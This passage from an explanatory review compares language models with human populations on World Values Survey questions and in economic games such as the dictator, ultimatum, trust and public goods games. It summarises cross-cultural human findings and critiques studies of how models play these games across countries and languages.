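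*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied this method to 146 WVS questions in 12 subject areas. Ten models, mostly open but including GPT-4o, answered for each of ten countries under six wordings, which gave 60 simulated respondents per country. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five have much more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States).

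In the table, the match is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer, rounded to the nearest option, was the same as the human one. Extra agreement is the share of variation that the main pattern explained among the models minus the share it explained among people. The first figure in each pair is for the less diverse countries.

| Subject | Match | Extra agreement among models |
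|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.121 / 0.228 |
| Religious values | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.176 / 0.167 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.150 / 0.202 |
| Economic values | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.082 / 0.139 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 / 0.44 | −0.305 / −0.031 |

The models' answers on corruption and religion were mostly right but too similar to one another, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. The answers on science and the economy were also too similar, but mostly wrong. The answers on well-being lacked the consensus that exists among people, especially in the less diverse countries.

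The design probably exaggerates some of these differences. Four of the six prompts asked how someone from the country would answer, and predictions about the same typical person should agree more than people's own answers do. Matching is also harder on longer scales. The science questions have ten options and the corruption questions have four, so a slightly wrong estimate is more likely to round to the wrong option on science. The well-being questions ask whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or safe shelter, which depends more on circumstances than on values.

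### Should users care more about steerability?

Reproducing a population's averages, disagreements and correlations would show that a model can represent that population's answers, but it would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it isn't asked to imitate anyone. For example, GPT-4o's answers were close to Jordan's only when the prompt told it to be Jordanian.

There is still a good case that steerability is what matters to users, because no default can suit everyone. GPT-4o's default was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on the map, so the two countries are at least 3.9 apart, and any single default would be at least 1.95 from one of them. Retraining a model for each country is expensive, whereas anyone can add a sentence to a prompt. Tao and colleagues point out that this also helps people who have to write in English for work but don't want to convey American values.

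This argument holds only if the model adapts to what users write. Users are more likely to mention where they live than to ask the model to answer as someone from there. When Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts said only that the user was from a particular country, GPT-5.4's answers moved just 0.007 closer to that country's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's moved 0.038 closer, and Qwen3-235B's moved slightly further away.

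A more responsive model may also stereotype. An atheist in Accra who wants help with a eulogy could get one full of scripture because most Ghanaians are religious. Durmus and colleagues found that prompts naming a country could lead a model to justify its answers with stereotypes. To guard against a similar problem in their value personas, Abels and colleagues warned in their instructions that a person who opposes homosexuality need not be conservative in general, and that someone who votes need not care much about politics. Without such warnings, the personas predicted real answers less accurately.

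Users could avoid some of this by telling the model what they value instead of where they are from. In Abels and colleagues' test, adding nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference, so a few stated values may replace much of what a model would otherwise assume from nationality. That result comes from predicting survey averages and may not hold for advice to one person.

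## Economic games and how human societies differ in them

Someone can rate fairness as very important on a questionnaire and still keep all the money when given some to divide. Economists therefore have people play games for real money in which treating others well lowers a player's own earnings. This makes a generous choice harder to dismiss as a polite answer. Researchers have run the same games in many societies, so the results provide a second set of human data to compare a model with.

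### Four games

Most of this research uses four games. The table draws on a summary by Levitt and List (2007) in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* and on the student averages that Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) reported in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*.

| Game | Who moves | What selfish players would do | What people usually do | Value it is said to measure |
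|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum with another, who has no say | Keep everything | Students give 20–30% on average, though many give nothing | Altruism, fairness |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a share, and a responder accepts it or rejects it so that both get nothing | Offer the smallest possible amount; accept anything | Students offer 40–45% on average and reject offers of 20% about half the time | Fairness; willingness to punish unfairness |
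| Trust | The first player passes on some money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return | Return nothing, and so pass nothing | First players pass about half, and second players return more when they receive more | Trust; trustworthiness |
| Public goods | All players contribute to a pot at the same time, and the experimenter multiplies it and divides it equally | Contribute nothing | Players give about half in a single round, but often approach zero over many rounds | Altruism, fairness, willingness to cooperate if others do |

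Suppose the first player in a trust game passes 10 dollars to the second, and the experimenter triples it. If the second player returns 15 of the 30 dollars, both end up with 15. A selfish second player would keep all 30, and a first player who expected that would pass nothing.

In the public goods game, each player earns

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier / group size) × total contributions.

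With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, every token in the pot pays each player 1.6/4 = 0.4 tokens. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. If everyone contributes everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, the pot holds 60, so the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each. Whatever the others do, contributing a token costs a player 0.6 tokens but makes the group 0.6 tokens richer.

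### From a choice to a value

The same choice in a game can have different motives. A proposer who offers 40% in the ultimatum game may want to be fair or may just fear rejection. Henrich and colleagues give an example in which an offer of 40% is sure to be accepted and an offer of 10% is accepted two times out of three. Both offers earn the proposer 60% of the money on average, so a cautious and entirely selfish person might well offer 40%.

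The dictator game removes the fear of rejection because the recipient cannot refuse the offer. In the three societies where Henrich and colleagues ran both this game and the ultimatum game, average dictator offers were 60% (Hadza), 70% (Orma) and 86% (Tsimane) of average ultimatum offers. Fear of rejection may explain why ultimatum offers were higher, but it does not explain why people gave what they did in the dictator game.

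Even a dictator's gift doesn't show what the giver considers fair. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe an equal split as the usual social norm in the dictator game. They explain giving with a formula in which people who share less than the norm pay a psychological cost:

*u* = *x* − *γ*(*c* − *c*\*)² if *c* is below *c*\*.

Here *x* is the money the person keeps, *c* the amount shared, *c*\* the norm and *γ* how much the person cares about following it. If a dictator has 10 dollars, then *x* = 10 − *c*, and the best choice is *c* = *c*\* − 1/(2*γ*), or zero if that is negative. Two people with different values can therefore make the same choice. Someone who thinks 5 dollars is fair but cares little about following that norm (*γ* = 0.2) will give 2.50, and so will someone who thinks 3 dollars is fair and cares a lot (*γ*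 = 1).

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly all the players were university students, and students in different countries played much alike. Then Joseph Henrich, later senior author on the Harvard ChatGPT study, found that the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, offered only 26% of the money on average in the ultimatum game. To check whether this was a fluke, twelve field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Players were anonymous to each other, played once and divided a sum worth at least a day's wages.

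Average offers ranged from about 25% to 58% of the money. In every society, at least half of the proposers offered more than the smallest possible amount. The table shows six of the societies.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Related custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | 4 of 20 (offers invented by the researcher) | Whaling crews divide each catch by fixed rules |
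| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters' meat goes equally to all other households |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat, but often reluctantly |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families cooperate little with one another |

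The Au and Gnau rejected offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. In their villages, a large, unrequested gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, so people often refuse such gifts. Someone who knew only the rules of the game might think that rejecting a high offer was a mistake.

The researchers explained the differences between societies with two scores. One was how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. The other, market integration, combined how often people traded in markets with the size of settlements and the complexity of political organisation. The fitted equation was approximately

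average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × cooperation score + 0.012 × market score.

It predicts 52% for Lamalera (scores of 7 and 9) and 34% for the Machiguenga (1 and 4.5). The two scores together accounted for 47% of the variation between societies, but they were subjective. They were based on rankings that the field researchers produced by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until everyone agreed with the order. The data also can't show whether markets make people more generous to strangers or generous people are better at building markets.

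The link between markets and offers mostly disappears within societies. In six of the seven societies with data on wage labour, people who worked for wages made about the same ultimatum offers as people who didn't. Age, sex, education and wealth didn't consistently predict offers either. Differences between societies explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so a society's average offer describes most of its members rather poorly, as national averages do in value surveys.

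### Punishing people who cooperate

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and social class in 16 cities play the public goods game with the payoffs worked out above. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds. In one version, players could punish each other after seeing the contributions. For each token a player spent on punishment, the punished player lost three.

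In earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, punishment had always increased cooperation, because players used it against free riders. In the new study, punishment clearly or probably increased cooperation in only 11 of the 16 cities. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
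| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The cities differed only slightly in how harshly students punished people who had contributed less than they had, but much more in how harshly they punished people who had contributed as much or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge is one likely motive, since in most cities students who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round.

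Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, but little more than half as much when players could punish each other. A researcher who used only one version of the game would therefore get a misleading picture of how the two groups differ.

Herrmann and colleagues also compared behaviour in the game with WVS answers on whether it is justifiable to evade taxes, claim benefits dishonestly or avoid paying a fare. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people condemned these acts less, and where the rule of law was weaker. This is some evidence that a national survey average can predict costly behaviour, but it is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests treated each group of four players as independent, while the survey averages varied only between about 15 countries.

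### Are the differences cultural?

Most cross-country studies test one city per country, so they can't separate a difference between countries from one between cities. As an example of this problem, *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) cites one earlier study that found higher offers in the United States than in Japan and another that found the reverse.

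A meta-analysis of ultimatum game experiments combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, including some of the small-scale societies. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of offers. Offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but rejection rates did. Responders in Asia rejected more offers than Americans. Rejection rates also differed within the United States, where responders in the west rejected fewer offers than those in the east.

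Oosterbeek and colleagues then tested whether seven national characteristics explained offers or rejections. Hofstede's scores for individualism and power distance did not, and neither did average income, income inequality or the WVS measures of trust and attitudes to competition. The only significant result was that proposers offered less in countries where people had more respect for authority, one of the ten items behind the cultural map. They tested 14 relationships, so one could easily be significant by chance, and only 13 of the countries had data on respect for authority.

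A null result from so few countries doesn't rule out a link. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, combined meta-analyses of several kinds of experiment, including the dictator game. They found that a country's individualism predicted results after controlling for economic development and cultural diversity within the country.

Oosterbeek and colleagues used each study's average offer because few papers reported how much the offers varied. Averages hide differences in how people play. Students in public goods games tend to contribute everything or nothing, while the Aché and Tsimane in Henrich and colleagues' study mostly chose amounts in between. The average contributions of the Aché and Tsimane were still similar to those usual in industrialised societies.

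### The Global Preference Survey

Running paid games with representative samples in dozens of countries would be very expensive, so Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, looked for survey questions that could replace the games. They first had people in Germany make paid choices in experiments and answer a wide range of questions. They kept the 12 questions that together best predicted the paid choices. In 2012 the polling company Gallup asked these questions of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which have about 90% of the world's population.

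The Global Preference Survey measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing or taking revenge for unfair treatment). The weight of each question comes from how well it predicted the paid choices. For altruism, after putting both answers on a common scale, the formula is

altruism = 0.635 × hypothetical donation + 0.365 × stated willingness to give to good causes.

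Trust depends on a single question, about whether other people have only the best intentions.

The team pretested the questions in 22 countries, had them translated and translated back, and scaled sums of money to each country's median income. Altruism, trust and positive reciprocity were highest in much of Asia and relatively low in sub-Saharan Africa. These traits, too, varied more within countries than between them.

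For comparisons with models, the survey has two advantages over most games. Its samples represent whole countries, and its questions have a demonstrated link to paid choices. But the researchers showed that link only in Germany, so measurement invariance is a problem here too, and pretesting whether people understand a question doesn't solve it.

### How good is the human baseline?

Many game experiments use small samples. Henrich and colleagues tested an average of 38 pairs per society, but only 10 pairs each of Kazakhs and Torguud Mongols. If individual offers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average from 10 proposers has a standard error of 15/√10, or nearly 5 points. The true average could plausibly be 9 points higher or lower. That 18-point range would cover more than half the distance between the lowest and highest average offers among the fifteen societies.

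For some populations, no data from economic games exist. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) had a model play as members of six small-scale societies. They found human dictator game results for only three of these societies, and no human results from any game for the Yanomami.

Students are a poor substitute for the general population in at least the dictator game, where their most common gift is nothing. Henrich and colleagues report that other adults in industrialised societies most often give half, and give between 40% and 50% on average. A player who always gives half would therefore look unusually generous compared with American students, but not with American adults.

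The size of the stakes matters less than one might expect. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, the predicted offer fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sum and the largest, which was 17.6% of a country's annual income per person. Responders did reject offers less often when more money was at stake. The procedure had a larger effect. Asking responders in advance for the lowest offer they would accept raised the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points compared with showing them an actual offer.

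Procedures also varied among the fifteen societies. One researcher explained the ultimatum game to the Aché by comparing it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, and another used cigarettes in Lamalera to avoid the appearance of gambling. These choices may have influenced the results, but they can't explain all the differences. When the same researcher used the same procedure, average offers were 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles.

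Players can also bring their own context to a game. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a village collection for something like a school or a road. They called it "the harambee game" and contributed 58% on average. Richer households are expected to give more to a real harambee, and richer Orma gave more in the game. Richer Orma did not make higher offers in the ultimatum game, which players did not associate with a harambee. This suggests that the Orma were following a rule for village collections rather than acting on a general disposition to be generous.

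A game with identical rules may therefore be a different social situation in each place. In experiments that Henrich and colleagues cite, even students contributed less to a public goods game when it was presented as a joint investment than when it was presented as funding a social event. To learn whether someone shares Orma values, a researcher would have to find out whether that person understands the situation as the Orma do, which an average contribution can't show.

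### Do games predict everyday conduct?

Levitt and List doubt that generosity in a laboratory shows how people behave elsewhere. They describe a person's satisfaction with an action as the sum of a moral part and a financial part:

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *a* is the action, *v* the amount at stake, *n* the strength of the social norm against the action and *s* how closely others are watching. In a laboratory *s* is high, because players know that a researcher is recording what they do, while *v* is usually low. Both should make people look more generous than they are when they sell a used car to a stranger. Levitt and List add that people who volunteer for experiments may differ from those who don't, and that the context of a decision matters. They recommend "great caution" in extending the results to other people and other situations.

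Using real money therefore solves only one of the problems with questionnaires. Generosity now costs participants money, but those who want to make a good impression may be willing to pay.

Colin Camerer, an economist who also worked on the fifteen-society study, wrote a reply to Levitt and List that Kremer (2024) summarises and criticises in *Generalizing from Lab Experiments*. Camerer mainly argues that most experimenters want to test general theories about behaviour, not forecast it in one particular setting. Levitt and List accept that generalising may matter less in such cases. But this defence doesn't help anyone who uses games to describe a population's values, because that requires generalising from the game to the rest of life.

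The parallels with daily life in the fifteen societies are more relevant evidence. The Orma themselves saw the resemblance to a harambee, and it closely fits the finding that wealth had an effect in only one of the two games. Other parallels are less convincing because the researchers drew them after they knew the results. Both the Aché and the Hadza share meat widely, but the researchers attribute the high Aché offers to this sharing and the low Hadza offers to the Hadza's reluctance to share. If the Hadza had offered half, their sharing would have seemed an equally good explanation.

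The Global Preference Survey provides broader support, since in almost all the countries, people who scored higher for altruism and related traits were more likely to say that they donated money, volunteered or helped strangers. But people reported this behavior themselves, so someone who likes to appear generous could both score highly for altruism and report more giving. The survey also supports the games only indirectly, because it asks questions chosen to predict how people play them.

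## Comparing models with cultural groups in economic games

A model can play the games that Henrich's and Herrmann's teams ran with people, though it has no real money at stake. Researchers give it the rules in writing, tell it how much money it has in the game and ask for its choice. In one-off games, the other player is usually imaginary. In repeated games, several copies of a model play one another while software calculates the payoffs and adds them to the next prompt.

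Researchers count each run as one participant, but as with questionnaires, more runs give a more exact picture of one model, not of a population. Researchers also have no standard procedure. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments. In four, researchers told the models about a hypothetical payment. In six they didn't, and in two they did so only for some tasks.

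### Comparisons with pooled human data

In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. In a kind of Turing test, they drew one choice at random from the model and one from the human data, then compared which was more typical of people. GPT-4 usually passed, and where its choices differed from the average person's, they tended to be more generous. Because the human data were pooled, the test couldn't show which country's players GPT-4 most resembled.

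Wang and colleagues used the same human data to test four newer models, collecting 100 valid answers per model in each role. The test included three of the games described earlier and the bomb game, in which a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box adds to the winnings, but one contains a bomb that wipes out everything won. The table shows how each model differed from people.

| Choice | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
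|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | higher | higher | no clear difference | higher |
| Ultimatum offer | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | higher |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | lower | no clear difference | lower | lower |
| Public goods contribution | no clear difference | higher | no clear difference | lower |
| Boxes opened | fewer | more | fewer | more |

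No single description fits all four models. GPT-4o gave away exactly half as dictator and would accept 1 dollar out of 100 as responder, every time. It was generous but, unlike many people, didn't punish unfairness. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen nearly always opened 50 boxes, while most people are more cautious and open fewer. Opening *k* boxes earns *k*(100 − *k*)/100 on average, which is highest at 50.

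GPT-4o passed the Turing test in every game, but the test rewards a model for always making the most common choice. Suppose 40% of people give half, 30% give nothing, and 10% each give a tenth, a fifth and three tenths. A model that always gives half will tie with a randomly chosen person 40% of the time and look more human the other 60%. It will pass easily while showing none of the disagreement among people.

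Wang and colleagues also measured how much the choices varied, using the average standard deviation relative to the range of possible choices. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama's variation was closest to people's, but it failed the Turing test in two of the games, more than any other model. The models ran at their developers' default temperatures, which were 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, so temperature may account for some of the differences.

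How generous a model looks also depends on which people it is compared with. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same Llama model gave away 46.4% of the money as dictator, compared with an average of about 28% in a review of human experiments. In the earlier test, Llama's gifts were not clearly different from people's, but the two studies used different prompts as well as different human data.

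### Synthetic members of small-scale societies

Comparisons with particular populations are much less common. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, noted that systematic comparisons across populations, countries and languages were still lacking. González Bonorino and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt, simulating the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché, Orma and Yanomami.

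Their software searched Google for the characteristics of each society and extracted the most relevant passages from the top results. GPT-4 condensed these into a profile covering topics such as kinship, values and the economy. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 this profile as its system prompt, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the society, and called the result a synthetic cultural agent. In each role, the agent answered yes or no 100 times to each of eleven splits of a day's wages, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

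The agents rejected far more ultimatum offers than real people did.

| Society | Offers rejected by people | Offers of 10–30% rejected by the agent | Equal splits rejected by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 0% | 73% | 39% |
| Hadza | 24% | 77% | 17% |
| Machiguenga | 5% | 54% | 43% |
| Orma | 4% | 72% | 46% |
| Tsimane | 0% | 68% | 41% |
| Yanomami | no data | 91% | 63% |

The first column covers only the offers people actually made, whereas the agents had to consider every split. A fairer comparison is possible for two societies. Real Hadza rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less, and real Machiguenga rejected 10%. For offers of 10% and 20%, the Hadza agents rejected about 87% and the Machiguenga agents about 54%.

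González Bonorino and colleagues argue that the agents resemble people qualitatively, because the Hadza agent rejected more low offers than the Machiguenga agent. They also suggest that the high rejection rates may reflect how far these societies have joined the market economy since the original fieldwork. But people in market economies rarely reject an equal split, and the Aché agent rejected one 39 times out of 100.

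The proposers' choices also fit the human data poorly. Real Machiguenga offered 26% on average, but the Machiguenga agent agreed to offer 60% in 75 of 100 runs, more often than any other agent.

The dictator game results are hard to interpret. The prompt described a split that an experimenter had proposed and asked whether the agent accepted it, without explaining what would happen if it refused. According to the published counts, the six agents together accepted 178 of 6,600 splits. The Yanomami agent accepted only 4 of 1,100, and the researchers describe it as close to purely self-interested. But a selfish player would have accepted the split that let it keep everything, and the agent refused that one 99 times out of 100. It is more likely that the prompt led the model to refuse almost anything.

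The researchers acknowledge another weakness, which is that they based the profiles mostly on articles by Western outsiders, from Wikipedia to *National Geographic*. An agent given such a profile may behave as outsiders imagine the Hadza would. The phrase "strong sharing ethic" could easily mislead a model about the Hadza, who give little in the dictator game.

### Taxi drivers in Dhaka and students in St. Gallen

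Song and colleagues compared models with people in four cities, using choices between lotteries. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, the age, sex, education, income and city of each real participant. From the choices they estimated risk aversion, *r*, with the formula

*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *x* is the amount won and *U* is how much the person values it. An *r* of zero means that only the average winnings matter, and a higher *r* means more caution.

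| City | Participants | People's *r* | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One of the Sydney lotteries was a coin toss that paid 20 dollars or 50 cents. A person with the Sydney participants' average *r* would value it the same as a certain 7.30 dollars, compared with 5.60 dollars at o1-mini's *r* and 1.70 dollars at GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was much more cautious than the participants in every city, even though the prompt told it to focus on expected values. In Hong Kong, o1-mini was less cautious than the participants, although the study's summary describes both models as more cautious than people.

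GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, but this may not reflect cultural knowledge, because the cities didn't all have the same lotteries. Sydney and Hong Kong used one set, with the Hong Kong amounts 100 times larger, while Dhaka and Nanjing each used a different set. A model that chose in the same way for every city could therefore get different values of *r*. The samples weren't comparable either. All the participants in Dhaka were male taxi drivers without a degree, whereas 85.5% of those in Nanjing had one.

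Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models more closely with one population. Teo had groups of four Qwen 2.5 models play Herrmann and colleagues' ten-round public goods game under 360 combinations of model size, temperature and other settings, then compared them with the 96 students who had played without punishment in St. Gallen, Switzerland.

No combination reproduced the students' choices. There was typically a contribution level at which the share of players who gave that much or less differed by 40 to 50 percentage points between the models and the students. The students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, as people's usually do when others free-ride, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. When Teo told the largest model the others' average contribution in a single question, its replies were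 similar to those of cooperative people, who give about half a token more for every extra token from the others. However, the model did not behave like people over ten rounds.

Teo also let the models punish each other. Punishment didn't raise contributions, and the models sometimes punished contributors. This pattern is closer to Herrmann and colleagues' results from Muscat or Athens than to their results from the Western cities. But a model that misunderstood the punishment stage could produce the same pattern, so it isn't good evidence that Qwen has Omani values.

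### Games in other languages

A model's match with the speakers of a language would be easier to believe if the model played differently in that language. In Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, groups of three played a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. In each of ten rounds, a player either contributed 10 or kept it. The software multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and split it equally among the three players, so contributing left a player 6.33, 3.33 or 0.33 worse off than keeping the 10.

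The models contributed more when contributing cost less. In both English and Vietnamese, they contributed about 40–60% of the time at first and then less often, unlike Teo's Qwen models. Contributions often fell faster and further in Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may evoke fairness norms more strongly.

The evidence for this is thin. Each condition had only six to ten runs, so chance alone could easily shift a contribution rate by ten percentage points. The effect also depended on the model. When told to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about the same in both. In a separate game about penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the small decimal amounts in the Vietnamese prompt and tried to maximize the penalty. A difference between languages can therefore result from a model misunderstanding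 the prompt.

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games between pairs of older GPT and Claude models in English and three Indian languages. These are the results for the ultimatum game, which allowed several rounds of bargaining over 100 units.

| Language | Average first offer | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
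| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

The lower offers in Punjabi and the lower agreement rates in Gujarati and Punjabi were statistically significant and persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or wrote part of it in the language's own script. In a buying and selling game, however, the models reached agreement slightly more often in all three Indian languages than in English, so using these languages didn't make the models tougher in general.

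The instructions may explain some of the difference. In the Indian-language games, the prompt told each model to speak and bargain only in the game's language and to "negotiate accordingly". The English prompts had no such line. In the Punjabi games, for example, a model might respond by imitating a Punjabi trader, and its bargaining could then reflect a stereotype rather than something it learned from Punjabi text.

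In Song and colleagues' comparison with human data, prompting in the local language usually didn't bring the models closer to the human results. GPT-4o's *r* for Nanjing rose from 0.357 with an English prompt to 0.951 with a Chinese one, but the human participants' *r* was 0.130. For Hong Kong, Chinese prompts also moved both models further from the human figure. Neither the Vietnamese nor the Indian-language study reports how speakers of those languages play the same games, so their results show that language affects how a model plays, but not that it brings the model closer to those speakers.

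### When only the numbers change

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same amount doesn't change which choice is best, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if neither does, each gets 6. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 10 and the other gets no penalty. They multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 ten-round games in five languages.

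| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok could look extremely selfish or extremely cooperative, depending on the units. Stakes affect how people play too, but usually only modestly. The five models reacted differently, so averaging them would hide most of the change.

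Within each model, the effect of the scale varied by a factor of about two across languages. Four of the five models were most sensitive to it in English. Han and colleagues don't attribute this to culture, because the prompts weren't equivalent. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but followed them with an instruction to maximise reward.

With the two smallest multipliers, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". Qwen and Grok did so with larger ones too. Han and colleagues couldn't establish why. The models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, since the story is about a criminal interrogation, but that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini followed the instruction normally once the penalties were larger.

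### No stakes and familiar games

A model loses nothing by giving away 50 imaginary dollars, so its choice is much closer to a questionnaire answer about how much one ought to give. Telling the model that it will be paid doesn't solve this. In a separate task about dividing points, Wang and colleagues found that removing the hypothetical payment didn't substantially change how consistent the models' choices were. They still recommend describing the usual payment, to keep the instructions the same as those given to people.

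A second problem, which also affects the WVS, is that models' training data very probably include textbook accounts of the dictator game and the results for the small-scale societies, which have been public since 2001. If a model told to play as a Machiguenga makes a low offer, it may be reproducing the published finding instead of predicting what a Machiguenga would do.

Some of the models' choices do look like recalled solutions. Teo also used a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. People's guesses average about 37 and are widely spread. The largest Qwen model answered 44.44 at every temperature, which is exactly two thirds of two thirds of 100. In the public goods game, it contributed more when the number of rounds was indefinite than when it was fixed, as theory suggests. Yet it usually didn't contribute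 less in a round the prompt identified as the last, which suggests that it applied a general rule for each type of game instead of working through the particular one. Neither result proves that the model memorised anything, since a simple calculation could also produce 44.44.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that Llama doesn't just recall a stored answer for each game. They compared its internal activity when the prompt called it generous and when the prompt called it selfish, and identified features, or recurring patterns of activity, that differed. They then strengthened or weakened these features while the model played other games. As the first player in a trust game, Llama passed on 16.4% of its money by default, 43.2% when they pushed the features towards generosity and 2.8% when they pushed them towards selfishness. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. The features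 therefore influence generosity in several games.

But the default results also show that a model's behavior in one game can be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Llama gave away nearly half its money as dictator, more than people usually do, but passed on about a sixth in the trust game, where people usually pass half. A researcher who ran only one of these games would call Llama either unusually generous or unusually distrustful, depending on the game.

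### Labels, formats and reasoning

In Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, changing "generous" to "selfish" in the prompt, which is relevant to giving, reduced Llama's average gift from 49.1% to 22.1%. In Wang and colleagues' test, even switching the answer format from a free choice of number to a list of 21 options changed the result significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and game. Assigning the model a sex, age, education, ethnicity or occupation did so in 36%, and occupation had the largest effect.

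The name or tone of a game affects people as well as models, so researchers need to check whether it affects both in the same way. Teo described the public goods game in neutral, cooperative or competitive terms. The larger Qwen models contributed less when the description was competitive, which makes sense, but the smaller ones contributed more.

Reasoning before choosing may also change a model's choice, but many of these tests don't allow it. González Bonorino and colleagues had the model answer yes or no first and explain afterwards, so the explanation couldn't influence the decision. One Hadza agent rejected an offer of $6 out of $10, then explained that taking more than the proposer would violate equality. Sinha and colleagues told their models not to reason step by step, to isolate the effect of language.

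Teo cites two studies from 2025 in which models trained to reason free-rode more in public goods games than other models did. In the lottery study, o1-mini was closer than GPT-4o to the real participants in three cities and about equally far off in Dhaka. These results could be consistent, since reasoning could make a model both more selfish and less cautious. But the studies compare models that differ in more than whether they reason. A better test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

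### Whose money is it?

A dictator game prompt usually tells the model that it has some money. When a model divides money in practice, it will nearly always be acting for someone else. If a user asks it to split a bill, being generous means giving away the user's money. A model's choice to give half might reflect its own standard of fairness or its prediction of what the user would want, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

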